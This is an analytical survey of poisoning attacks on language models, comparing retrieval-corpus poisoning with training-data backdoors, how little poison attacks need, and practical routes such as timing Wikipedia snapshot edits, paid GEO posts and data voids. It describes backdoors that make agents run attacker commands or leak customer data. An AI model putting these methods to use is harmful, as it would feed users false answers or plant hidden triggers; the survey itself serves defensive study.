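*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attacks on language models by when the attacker acts, from the collection of training data to the retirement of the system. Knowing this is often more useful to a defender than knowing the attack's name, because it shows who could have prevented the attack and what a repair would involve. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that "poisoning" is too loose a term on its own, because attackers can poison pretraining data, a retrieval corpus, an agent's memory or the logs that operators monitor.

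Some surveys treat the retrieval corpus, or store, as a separate stage of attack, while others classify attacks on it under training or inference.

### Three phases and three answers

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, divide attacks into pre-training, fine-tuning and inference. They put *PoisonedRAG*, BadRAG, TrojanRAG, AgentPoison and the grammar-mistake attack by Long and colleagues under inference, the phase in which the model's parameters are fixed and an attacker can only manipulate the prompt or outside resources such as a retrieval database. *PoisonedRAG* fits this definition because it changes no weights, but TrojanRAG and the grammar-mistake attack do not, because they train the retriever and leave only the generator's parameters fixed.

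In *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, Xu and Parhi (2025) group attacks into three stages (training, inference and service deployment) and put *PoisonedRAG* under training. They list it among "input-based" attacks, which they define as changing the training dataset. Yet they describe the *PoisonedRAG* attacker as adding text to an external database, which the retriever fetches at inference. They probably put it under training because they treat poisoning and backdoors as one topic and discuss that topic there.

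*A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues, 2025) divides the lifecycle into training, inference and deployment, and discusses retrieval in all three phases. The training section names RAG pipelines as a possible route for backdoors. The inference section covers altered evidence that makes a RAG system state falsehoods, and the deployment section covers the risks of depending on external data sources.

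None of these schemes has an obvious place for text that reaches a system after training but before anyone asks a question.

### Surveys with finer stages

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use eight stages: data collection, pretraining, alignment, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool use, and deployment and maintenance. A planted document falls under retrieval and memory. A retriever tampered with before the victim downloaded it would presumably fall under packaging and supply chain.

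*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the lifecycle into 32 stages in four layers: data, models, distribution and applications. The vector store and retrieval are separate stages in the application layer. Batzolis and colleagues start a new stage where there is a material change in who could attack, what they could tamper with, or how they could reach it. They call this rule a heuristic, and they derived the stages from earlier frameworks rather than from measurements of attacks. Even so, the rule gives a way to argue about disputed cases.

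Surveys devoted to RAG classify attacks by system component instead of by stage in the model's lifecycle. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sort them by three modules: construction of the vector database, the retriever and the generator. They put poisoning under database construction and note that it requires no access to the language model's weights. They also say that poisoning mainly targets the retriever and the generator. The poisoned text enters through the database but takes effect in the other two modules, so a survey that sorted attacks by target would classify poisoning differently.

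Xu and colleagues' survey covers four attack surfaces: poisoning before retrieval, manipulation during retrieval, exploitation of the retrieved context, and extraction of private knowledge. They include a risk only if external knowledge carries the threat, gives attackers a route that a prompt-only model lacks, or makes the threat considerably more persistent, transferable or far-reaching. This excludes ordinary jailbreaks and the leaking of memorised training data, but includes a tampered retriever or generator when the attack fundamentally depends on access to external knowledge.

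For agents, a stage can be part of a loop that runs many times during one task. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into planning, memory and tools, and counts PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG and AgentPoison as memory attacks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead follows a memory through six phases: writing, storage, retrieval, execution, sharing, and forgetting or rollback. It puts AgentPoison under writing, where the planted records enter, although they take effect later.

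### What BackdoorAgent measured

BackdoorAgent also reports experiments, whose main results seem to show that poisoned memory is unusually persistent. The software tampers with one component of an agent at a time and logs every step. Feng and colleagues used it to run seven attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, browse the web and drive. For GPT models, the abstract reports "trigger persistence" in 43.58 percent of planning attacks, 77.97 percent of memory attacks and 60.28 percent of tool attacks.

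These numbers are actually average attack success rates. Averaging the rates for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini on each task (question answering, coding and driving) gives the same three figures. An attack counted as successful if the agent did what the attacker wanted, regardless of how many steps the trigger's influence had lasted. The logs could have been used to measure persistence, but these figures don't measure it.

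They are also weak evidence that memory is the most vulnerable component. The planning figure comes from one attack and the memory figure from three, so the choice of attacks could explain the gap. The averages leave out the web task, where each of the three memory attacks succeeded less than 9 percent of the time with GPT-4o mini.

### The argument for a separate stage

The argument for treating the store as a stage of its own has six premises:

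1. The people who write the store are different from those who train the model.
2. The store changes after deployment.
3. Its contents affect answers without any update to the weights.
4. The effect is immediate and limited to questions that retrieve the text.
5. Deleting the text undoes the effect.
6. The text keeps working after the operator replaces the generator.

If all six hold, neither "training" nor "inference" describes an attack on the store well. Each of them faces an objection, however.

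Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, so an attacker who controls a web page might reach a training set as well as a retrieval corpus. But different people decide what goes into each. A company that rents a model from OpenAI chooses which documents to index but has no say in what OpenAI trained the model on. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore distinguish attackers who control content that a system may retrieve from attackers who influence training data. To protect retrieval, they recommend measures such as lists of approved sources and tight limits on what the model may do. Their measures for training data include signing datasets and removing duplicates.

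**Change after deployment.** This is the weakest premise, because models change too. Batzolis and colleagues have a separate stage for updates, which can spread automatically and often without manual review. Some stores also never change. Karpukhin and colleagues searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, so an attacker would have had to edit Wikipedia before the copy was made. A more accurate premise is that new text can usually go live without anyone training or releasing a new model.

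Zhou and colleagues' scheme implies an objection to treating the retrieval store as a separate stage, since a retrieved text is just part of the input at inference and doesn't update the weights. This is right for the generator, which receives the same words whether a user pasted a false paragraph into the question or the retriever fetched it. But a pasted paragraph normally affects one conversation, while a planted document is in place before anyone asks and can affect people who have never had contact with the attacker. A filter that checks only what users type would miss the planted document.

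Backdoored retrievers are harder to classify because the attack changes the model's weights. They belong to the training stage, or to the supply chain if the attacker edits a finished model. A single "retrieval" stage would group them with planted documents, which need a different repair. Clop and Teglia's attack belongs in two stages because the attacker supplies both poisoned fine-tuning data and a planted document.

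A planted text can take effect immediately or after a delay. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that reads a manipulated web page, saves a summary in its memory, and retrieves it days or weeks later during another task. A detector that examines one exchange at a time would not connect the two events.

One page can poison both a retrieval store and a training set. Suppose an attacker edits a public wiki in March to give the wrong dose of a medicine, and a RAG system that indexes the wiki repeats the dose that evening. In April, a developer's crawler copies the page into the training data for a model due in the autumn. In May, an editor corrects the page, and the RAG system gives the right dose again after re-indexing it. The wrong dose is still in the training data, though a single page may or may not change the new model's answers.

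Batzolis and colleagues describe another route back to training, in which developers reuse feedback from a running application as training data, including anything an attacker put into it. One act can therefore start two attacks, which are still worth separating because the correction in May repaired the RAG system but left the crawler's copy unchanged.

**Repair by deletion.** Deletion has to cover whatever the system has derived from the poisoned text, as with the merged descriptions in a knowledge graph. Lin and colleagues report a study of an agent that repeatedly turned its experience into reusable skills and built new skills on the old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill descended from them recovered more, but not all of it, and this test assumed perfect knowledge of which skills descended from which.

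Some memories are not stored as text. In MemT-1.0, according to Lin and colleagues, each new memory changes a matrix of numbers while the model's learned parameters stay fixed. This store is separate from the model's weights, but an auditor can't simply open the matrix and delete a false sentence, as they could in a document collection. The premise about deletion is therefore safest for stores that keep plain text and a record of what was derived from it.

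Replacing the generator leaves the planted text in place, but may greatly change its effect. In BackdoorAgent's question-answering task, *PoisonedRAG* succeeded 93.48 percent of the time with GPT-5 mini and 15.72 percent with Qwen3-235B, with eight other models in between. These rates need some caution because GPT-5 mini also reportedly answered 57.38 percent of the attacked questions correctly, which is hard to reconcile with a 93 percent success rate for an attack meant to cause wrong answers. Even so, an argument that the store is a separate stage should assume only that the text survives a change of generator, since the next generator may be more or less easily misled.

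Poisoned training data can also outlast a model, if the developer trains the successor on the same data. The fact that a poisoned store can outlast a model therefore distinguishes the store more clearly from the weights than from a training set.

With these corrections, the argument supports treating planted documents as a separate stage of attack. The strongest reasons are that the attacker tampers with something other than the weights, that a different organisation may control it, and that repair does not require retraining. Under Batzolis and colleagues' rule, the change in what the attacker tampers with and how they reach it would be enough to justify a separate stage. The argument does not support including backdoored retrievers in that stage.

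### Retrieval poisoning and training-data poisoning compared

The comparison below assumes a store of plain text and a poisoned model that developers have already released.

| | Retrieval poisoning | Training-data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The attacker gets text into a system's corpus or into a source that it indexes | The attacker gets text into data that a developer uses for training or fine-tuning |
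| Delay | Can act as soon as the operator indexes the text | Cannot act until training ends and somebody deploys the model |
| Persistence | Lasts until the operator removes the text and anything derived from it | Can last as long as people use the weights, and may survive further training |
| Reach | Affects questions that retrieve the text, in every system that indexes it | Can affect every system that uses the model, though a backdoor also needs its trigger |
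| Traceability | The operator can log and inspect the passages behind an answer | The weights keep no readable record of which training text caused an answer |
| Repair | Delete the text and rebuild the index and any derived records | Retrain, try to remove the behaviour, or replace the model |

Retrieval poisoning usually has a narrower reach than training-data poisoning, but this depends on the source. A false file in one company's corpus affects that company's users, while a false Wikipedia article could reach many unrelated systems. The article may therefore affect more people than a poisoned fine-tuning set for one company's model.

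The difference in traceability is well supported in principle. De Maio and colleagues say that flaws from training are especially hard to detect later because they are embedded in the parameters and often look like intended behaviour. For retrieval, Xu and colleagues list RAG-Forensics, which traces a malicious answer to the passages that caused it, and *Who Taught the Lie?*, which scores each passage's responsibility. But a log helps only if the operator keeps it and somebody notices the bad answer.

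The evidence on persistence is less complete. Zhou and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. In the same research, training against adversarial prompts hid the behaviour instead of removing it. They also describe an attack that places a backdoor in a model's deeper layers, because fine-tuning mainly changes the top ones. These results don't show how long ordinary false claims in training data continue to affect a model. A planted document that nobody notices could outlast a model that its developer replaces every few months.

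The repairs also involve different people. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that some incidents require an operator to quarantine memories, while others require retraining or withdrawing a model. An operator who rents a model can quarantine memories but has to ask the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

### Which classification to use

The inference phase is enough for studying how a generator responds to false or malicious text, because the generator's input is the same wherever the text came from. An experiment can therefore place a passage directly in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues' scheme works for this purpose if "fixed parameters" refers only to the generator. Xu and Parhi's placement of *PoisonedRAG* under training has no clear use and might lead readers to inspect training data that the attacker never touched.

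An organisation that has to assign responsibility needs a separate stage for the store, as in Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's eight stages, because the person who approves documents is often not the person who chooses models. Batzolis and colleagues' scheme can locate a weakness more precisely, but it has 53 units to assess, including its operational and governance categories. They acknowledge the burden and suggest that organisations begin with the four layers.

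Xu and colleagues' survey is better suited to finding gaps in RAG research, because it matches each attack surface with a layer of defence. BackdoorAgent's three components help researchers plan controlled tests in which they tamper with memory but leave planning and tools alone. Lin and colleagues' phases are the most useful for an agent that writes its own memories, because they separate when a false record enters from when it causes harm, and treat removal as a phase that can fail in its own ways.

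## How much poison an attacker needs

Papers on retrieval poisoning and on training-data poisoning both report that attackers need very little poison, but they measure it in different units, and the same attack can look tiny in one unit and large in another. Some papers count planted texts per target question or per trigger. Others give the poison's share of the retrieval corpus, training examples or training tokens.

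### Texts per question, texts per trigger and share of the corpus

For *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues planted five texts per target question in a Natural Questions corpus of 2,681,468 texts:

$$\frac{5}{2{,}681{,}468} \approx 0.00019\%$$

Those five texts target only one question. Targeting 100 questions takes 500 texts, or about 0.019 percent of the corpus, and targeting 2,000 questions takes 10,000 texts. The poisoned share of the corpus therefore depends mostly on how many questions the attacker targets.

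In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) planted one text for each of 3,452 test questions and reports a poisoning rate of 0.016 percent for a corpus of 21 million passages. In the corpus of 361,000 passages that Qian used for the main Natural Questions tests, one text per question is almost 1 percent.

In an extreme case, Lu and colleagues tested ToxicRAG on a Natural Questions corpus so small that one planted text per question came to about 45 percent of it. They counted a retrieval as successful if any planted document appeared, even one written for a different question.

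Counting texts also leaves out their length, and an attacker limited to one document can write a longer one. One ToxicRAG text can have up to 220 words, while the false paragraphs in five *PoisonedRAG* texts total about 150 words, plus five copies of the question.

*PoisonedRAG* used five poisoned texts per question, but the attack can work with fewer. When Qian reran it with one text per question, the attack still succeeded on 48.2 percent of questions, with Llama-2-7B as the generator and GPT-4 as the judge.

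Attacks with a trigger are most naturally measured in texts per trigger. Phantom, the attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, needs one document for all questions that contain a chosen name. One document is about 0.00001 percent of a corpus of 8.8 million passages. AgentPoison planted two health records in one agent's memory (0.3 percent of it) and 20 driving records in another's (0.09 percent).

The corpus poisoning rate of 0.048 percent that Long and colleagues describe as minimal amounts to about 10,000 of 21,015,324 passages, or a million words at 100 words per passage. The rate does not include the poisoned training data that the attack also needs.

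For knowledge graphs, the measure of poison is the number of false triples per wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues found that adding triples strengthened the attack up to about four per wrong answer and had little effect after that.

Papers are hard to compare because they usually differ in several ways at once. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that the effect of the poison budget is hard to separate from the effects of the documents' content, the attacker's knowledge of the question and the number of questions under attack.

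### Why corpus size matters so little

A planted text reaches the top-k if fewer than k other passages score higher, so passages on other subjects are almost irrelevant. Suppose the corpus consists of groups of passages, where group $g$ has $N_g$ passages and each has a probability $p_g$ of outscoring the planted text. The expected number of higher-ranked passages is

$$\sum_g N_g\, p_g$$

In the invented example below, a passage on the question's subject has a 1 in 500 chance of outscoring the planted text, and an unrelated passage has a 1 in 100 million chance.

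| Corpus | Passages on the subject | Unrelated passages | Expected passages ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 2.7 million | 2 + 0.027 = 2.03 |
| Ten times the unrelated text | 1,000 | 27 million | 2 + 0.27 = 2.27 |
| Five times the text on the subject | 5,000 | 2.7 million | 10 + 0.027 = 10.03 |

If k is five, the retriever would usually return the planted text from the first two corpora but not from the third. Adding 24.3 million unrelated passages has little effect on the attack, but adding 4,000 relevant ones makes it fail.

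Zou and colleagues asked the same questions over a larger corpus, the 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages that Karpukhin and colleagues had used. The table gives the black-box attack success rate, then the share of the five retrieved texts that the attacker had planted.

| Questions | Size of original corpus | Original corpus | 21 million Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% (96%) | 95% (95%) |
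| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% (89%) | 94% (95%) |

The attack on the MS-MARCO questions did slightly better in a Wikipedia corpus more than twice the size of the original. The original corpus comes from the web, so it probably contains closer matches to those questions than Wikipedia does. The Natural Questions result is weaker evidence, because its original corpus also came from Wikipedia and the larger one may mostly add unrelated articles.

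Corpus size mattered more in Qian's tests, though a corpus 58 times larger lowered retrieval by only about 10 percentage points. The planted text reached the top ten for 84.6 percent of questions with 361,000 passages and for 74.2 percent in a sampled test with 21 million. Qian's method takes the genuine passage that ranks first for the question, edits it and adds a false claim. Unlike *PoisonedRAG*, it doesn't copy the question, so the planted text probably scores only about as well as the best genuine passages. A few more good matches can then push it out of the top ten.

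The corpus's content can matter as well as its size. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that an attack on a collection of computer-security questions and answers had an overall success rate of 11.1 percent, which was one success in a pilot of only nine trials. On Wikipedia passages, the retriever returned the planted documents together in all 25 trials, but the attack never met the paper's standard for stealth.

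Documents that target a whole topic may be more sensitive to corpus size, because one text has to stay close to many different questions. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) therefore measures such attacks on 5,000 unseen questions per topic, in corpora of 10,000 to 500,000 documents. It also questions whether large systems should still be tested with exact search, which compares the question with every passage. Many of them use approximate search, which can miss a high-scoring passage.

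### When honest passages raise the price

The number of texts an attacker needs depends on k. If the attacker plants $N$ texts for a question, their share of the retrieved text is at most

$$\frac{\min(N,k)}{k}$$

Five planted texts can make up all of the retrieved texts when k, the number retrieved, is five, half of them when k is ten, and a tenth when k is 50. Zou and colleagues found that the attack success rate stayed high while k was no larger than $N$, the number of planted texts, and fell as k grew beyond that. With k at 50, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41 percent of HotpotQA questions.

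An attacker can respond by planting more texts, which raised the success rate again when k was 50. Filling half of the 50 slots takes 25 texts per question, or 2,500 for 100 questions. Planting more than k texts for a question gains almost nothing, because the generator receives only k.

A larger k adds more text, but many questions have only a few relevant passages, so the added text may not answer the question. If the next 45 passages are mostly off topic, they dilute the false claim without contradicting it, which may be why the attack still worked fairly often at k = 50.

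The amount of poison needed should also vary with the question. Dozens of passages may state who wrote *Hamlet*, so an attacker who targets that question has to outrank or outnumber many correct passages. A company's refund period may appear in a single file, so a planted text about refunds may compete with only one correct passage. Research datasets contain both kinds of question, so an average success rate can hide a large difference between them.

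### The 250-document study

Researchers studying poisoned pretraining data had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1 percent. Developers train larger models on more data, so an attacker would need more poisoned text to reach the same share. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

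In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each contained a piece of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They trained every size on 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. They ran each configuration three times, which produced 72 models.

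The researchers measured success by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and an increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model had required 0.1 percent of its training data, the attacker would have had to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

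Ordinary documents probably dilute the poison so little because they don't contain the trigger, so training on them never teaches the model a different response to it. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples still mattered much more than their share. In another experiment, when they packed many poisoned examples into each training batch, the model had to be trained on more of them for the attack to work, perhaps because it had fewer separate opportunities to learn from them.

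The figure of 250 applies to a simple, harmless behaviour. The study didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and in one experiment further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

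### A harmful backdoor that survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that write computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. Only the web text was poisoned, so the backdoor had to survive three stages of clean training.

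The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an ordinary user's request. The most effective poisoned documents stated the link between trigger and command as fact, in formats such as manuals and change logs. Documents that imitated conversations were much less effective.

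With 0.1 percent of the training tokens poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command in a single attempt for 50.9 percent of requests with the file-path trigger, and at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent. With the rare-string trigger, the rates were 1.8 and 10.5 percent. Larger models were more vulnerable to both triggers.

This took far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues list 50,000 documents as 0.01 percent of the tokens, so 0.1 percent is about 500,000. They also tried smaller amounts of poison, some of them with less training data for the smaller models:

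| Parameters | Training tokens | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Success within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
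| 4 billion | 100 billion | File path | 250 | 0.00005% | 0% |

Neither the number of documents nor their share predicts these results. The same 50,000 documents gave success rates from 0.6 to 20.8 percent, with the highest at the middle share. But each row is a single run, and runs varied a lot. At 0.1 percent, three runs of the largest model with the rare string ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 percent. The 1.4 percent result is also weaker than it may appear, because it corresponds to 0.07 percent per attempt, or about one in 1,400.

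All five runs with 250 documents failed. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' result, because the behaviour was harder, there was extra training, and the documents were much shorter. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the earlier study, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens instead of 420,000.

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so a hundred examples can be a noticeable share. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as a customer-service agent on 4,000 clean examples plus some poisoned ones meant to teach it to leak a customer's data when a trigger appeared. The attack never succeeded with 40 poisoned examples, but it succeeded 1.02 percent of the time with 80 and 97.13 percent of the time with 100.

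Retrieval poisoning lacks the sharp threshold of training-data poisoning, where an attacker who falls slightly short may achieve nothing. In *PoisonedRAG*, a single poisoned text among the five retrieved was enough to change about half the answers.

The threshold also depends on the task. For a web-browsing agent with about 45,000 training examples, the attack never succeeded with fewer than 225 poisoned examples, but with 454 it succeeded 99.1 percent of the time. The attack therefore needed more poisoned examples than it did for the customer-service agent, but a smaller share of the training data, 1 percent instead of 2.5 percent.

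The choice of trigger also made a large difference. With 5 percent of the web data poisoned, a natural-language trigger worked 98.2 percent of the time, while a random-looking trigger of the same length worked 8.4 percent of the time. Poisoning 25 percent of the data raised the random-looking trigger's success rate to 59.0 percent, but also lowered the agent's success on ordinary tasks.

An attacker may not need access to the dataset. Developers often collect training examples by letting a stronger agent work on websites or with software tools. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in those environments, which made the stronger agent misbehave, and its actions became training examples. This produced 1,242 poisoned web examples, 2.3 percent of the data. After training, the new agent followed the hidden instruction in 91.65 percent of tests, up from 41 percent before. The best of four filters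 caught 69.3 percent of the poisoned examples, which would have left nearly 400, more than the minimum of 225 from the earlier web test.

### The budgets side by side

| Attack | Poison | Share | What it affects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 texts | 0.00019% of the corpus | One question | 97% false answers |
| Phantom | 1 text | 0.00001% of the corpus | Questions with one trigger | Text in the top five for 89–100% |
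| Long and colleagues | 10,000 passages, plus poisoned retriever training | 0.048% of the corpus, 20% of training questions | Questions with grammatical mistakes | A planted passage in the top five for 9–52% |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | 0.00016–0.0035% of training tokens | Any input with the trigger | Gibberish at every model size |
| Hu and colleagues | About 500,000 documents | 0.1% of training tokens | Requests with the file-path trigger | Harmful command in 50.9% of attempts |
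| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | 100 examples | 2.5% of fine-tuning examples | Tasks with the trigger | Data leak in 97% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web | 454 examples | 1% of fine-tuning examples | Tasks with the trigger | Data leak in 99% |

The shares in the third column cannot be ranked against each other. A corpus share is a fraction of the stored passages, most of which are irrelevant to the question, while a training share is a fraction of the text the model learns from. The attacks also have different goals. Getting a passage retrieved is easier than controlling an answer, and making a model write gibberish is easier than making an agent run a program.

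Souly and colleagues and Boisvert and colleagues found amounts of poison that were too small to work, so their numbers are close to the minimum an attacker needs. Long and colleagues used a single setting of 10,000 passages in their main test, so that number is just the amount they chose.

*PoisonedRAG* measures how many documents it takes to change a model's answer to one factual question. None of the three training studies measured this, so comparing five texts with 250 documents does not show that retrieval poisoning needs one-fiftieth as many documents.

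## How attackers get text into a retrieval corpus

Even if an attack needs only a few texts, the attacker still has to get them into the corpus. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) point out in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that research on poisoning RAG systems generally assumes this access. The success rates in most attack papers therefore apply only to attackers who have already placed their texts in the corpus. Almost anyone can add text to a corpus drawn from the open web, but very few people can add to a hospital's approved guidelines.

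The evidence is stronger for some routes than for others. In a demonstration, researchers plant text in a test system, or harmless text in a live one. A disclosed vulnerability is a flaw in a real product that researchers reported to its maker. In an attack in use, somebody targets the public for reasons other than research.

| Route | Who can use it | Main checks | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
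| Wikipedia | Anyone | Editors who revert bad edits | Estimate from edit records |
| Web pages and posts | Anyone with an account on a publishing site | Search ranking | Demonstration on live services |
| Forums | Anyone with an account | Moderators | Attack in use |
| Email | Anyone who can write to an employee | Spam and injection filters | Disclosed vulnerabilities |
| Shared drives | Employees, or someone using their accounts | Sharing permissions | Demonstration on a commercial product |
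| An agent's memory | Its users, or authors of pages it reads | Separate memories for each user | Demonstration |

### Wikipedia and lapsed websites

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but other editors often revert vandalism within minutes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way around this check for training data. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site, so developers download snapshots, which Wikipedia starts making on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot software goes through the articles in a fixed order, and an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article to within about an hour on average. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live page.

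Carlini and colleagues estimated how often this would work. Let $\hat{t}_i$ be the predicted snapshot time of article $i$, and let $a$ be an adjustment that the attacker applies to every prediction. The true time lies somewhere between $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$. The share of edits that get into the snapshot is then at least

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{t}_i + a \le t_i^{\text{low}}\right]\cdot\left(1 - p_{\text{rev}}(\hat{t}_i + a;\ t_i^{\text{high}})\right)$$

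where $D$ is the set of articles and $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the probability that an editor reverts the change before the snapshot. The first factor excludes edits that might come too late, and the second discounts those that come too early. With the best choice of $a$, the result is 0.065, or 6.5 percent of Wikipedia documents.

Carlini and colleagues based their 6.5 percent figure for English Wikipedia on 18 months of edit records and made no edits themselves. In those records, about 32 percent of reversions took more than an hour. The figure assumes no other defences, and they expect that limits on editing speed and bans on suspicious addresses would stop anyone from altering that much of the encyclopedia. It is more useful as a cautious estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit to a random article succeeds. For the other languages they studied, the estimate ranged from 0.95 to 25.3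 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent.

The estimate applies to snapshots. Live retrieval gives the attacker no fixed moment to aim for. Suppose a false edit stays up for ten minutes and users ask one relevant question a day, at a random time. A system that fetches the page for each question has a 10 in 1,440 chance, or about 0.7 percent, of reading the edit that day. A system that copies the page once a week has only a 0.1 percent chance of catching the edit, but would then serve it for a week. A RAG system built on an official snapshot, like Karpukhin and colleagues', has the same weakness as a training set, because an attacker can time an edit to the snapshot.

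Reversion times also cover only the edits that somebody noticed. Zhang and colleagues cite the "Zhemao hoaxes", hundreds of fake articles on Russian history that a single editor wrote for the Chinese Wikipedia and that went undiscovered for over a decade. The case suggests that plausible falsehoods on pages that get little attention can last far longer than vandalism, though it wasn't an attack on an AI system.

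Carlini and colleagues also studied expired domains. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who downloads one gets whatever is at those addresses at the time. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and replace its images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of either of two large datasets. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. An operator who regularly re-crawls a fixed list of trusted sites would presumably face the same risk with text.

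### Pages and posts written to be retrieved

Publishing a web page is easy, but getting a search service to retrieve it is harder. Companies now sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of getting a client's material into AI-written answers. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how successfully an ordinary publisher could do this with ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI.

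The researchers first recorded which sites the services cited. The 20 most-cited domains accounted for 20.5 to 70.8 percent of citations, depending on the service. The researchers then examined 22 publishing platforms connected to frequently cited domains. On 15 of these platforms, the barriers to opening an account and to posting were both low or medium. Of the 22, 18 had no visible review or one that took only minutes. An attacker can therefore post on a site that a service already cites often instead of trying to make a new site rank well.

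Liu and colleagues next invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and posted about it on favoured platforms. Eight of the ten services cited the posts within seven days, the quickest after about 24 hours and the slowest after more than five days. The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In a separate comparison on five pairs of topics, articles on favoured platforms appeared in answers sooner than matching articles elsewhere. The best result on a less favoured platform took 20 posts, and a self-hosted WordPress site was not cited for a week even with 40.

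This is strong evidence that an attacker can get text into a retrieval corpus, since the posts went through the services' real search systems. It is much weaker evidence that an attacker could change the answer to an ordinary question, because an invented concept has no legitimate pages competing for the top-k results. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that posts on other topics mostly failed to get through.

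An attacker can create a topic that no honest page covers, though. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes planting a page about an invented term, or about an invented detail of a real event, and then prompting people to ask about it. In one example, the false detail is that small aircraft are always red, and the event is the 2026 Singapore Airshow. The attacker might claim on social media to have seen only red aircraft there, so that readers ask a chatbot why. The planted page doesn't have to compete with honest pages about the claim, but the attacker has to reach the victims first, much as an attacker using AgentPoison has to get its trigger phrase into a request.

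Liu and colleagues also bought a GEO service for $14. The vendor published 13 posts about a fabricated research topic on five platforms within 28 minutes. Within an hour, one AI search service cited a post and repeated marker phrases that had been absent from its answers before the purchase. This shows that an attacker can hire someone to do the posting, though one purchase can't establish a success rate. Other vendors advertise similar campaigns across several platforms, so ordinary clients are probably buying them too.

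### Forums, reviews and support tickets

A forum comment has an advantage over a new page because the attacker can add it to a page that search engines already return. Zhang and colleagues studied this with deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a report with citations. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, through three open systems. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages retrieved came from sites where users write the content, most often Reddit. The systems also retrieved the same pages repeatedly, and one retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

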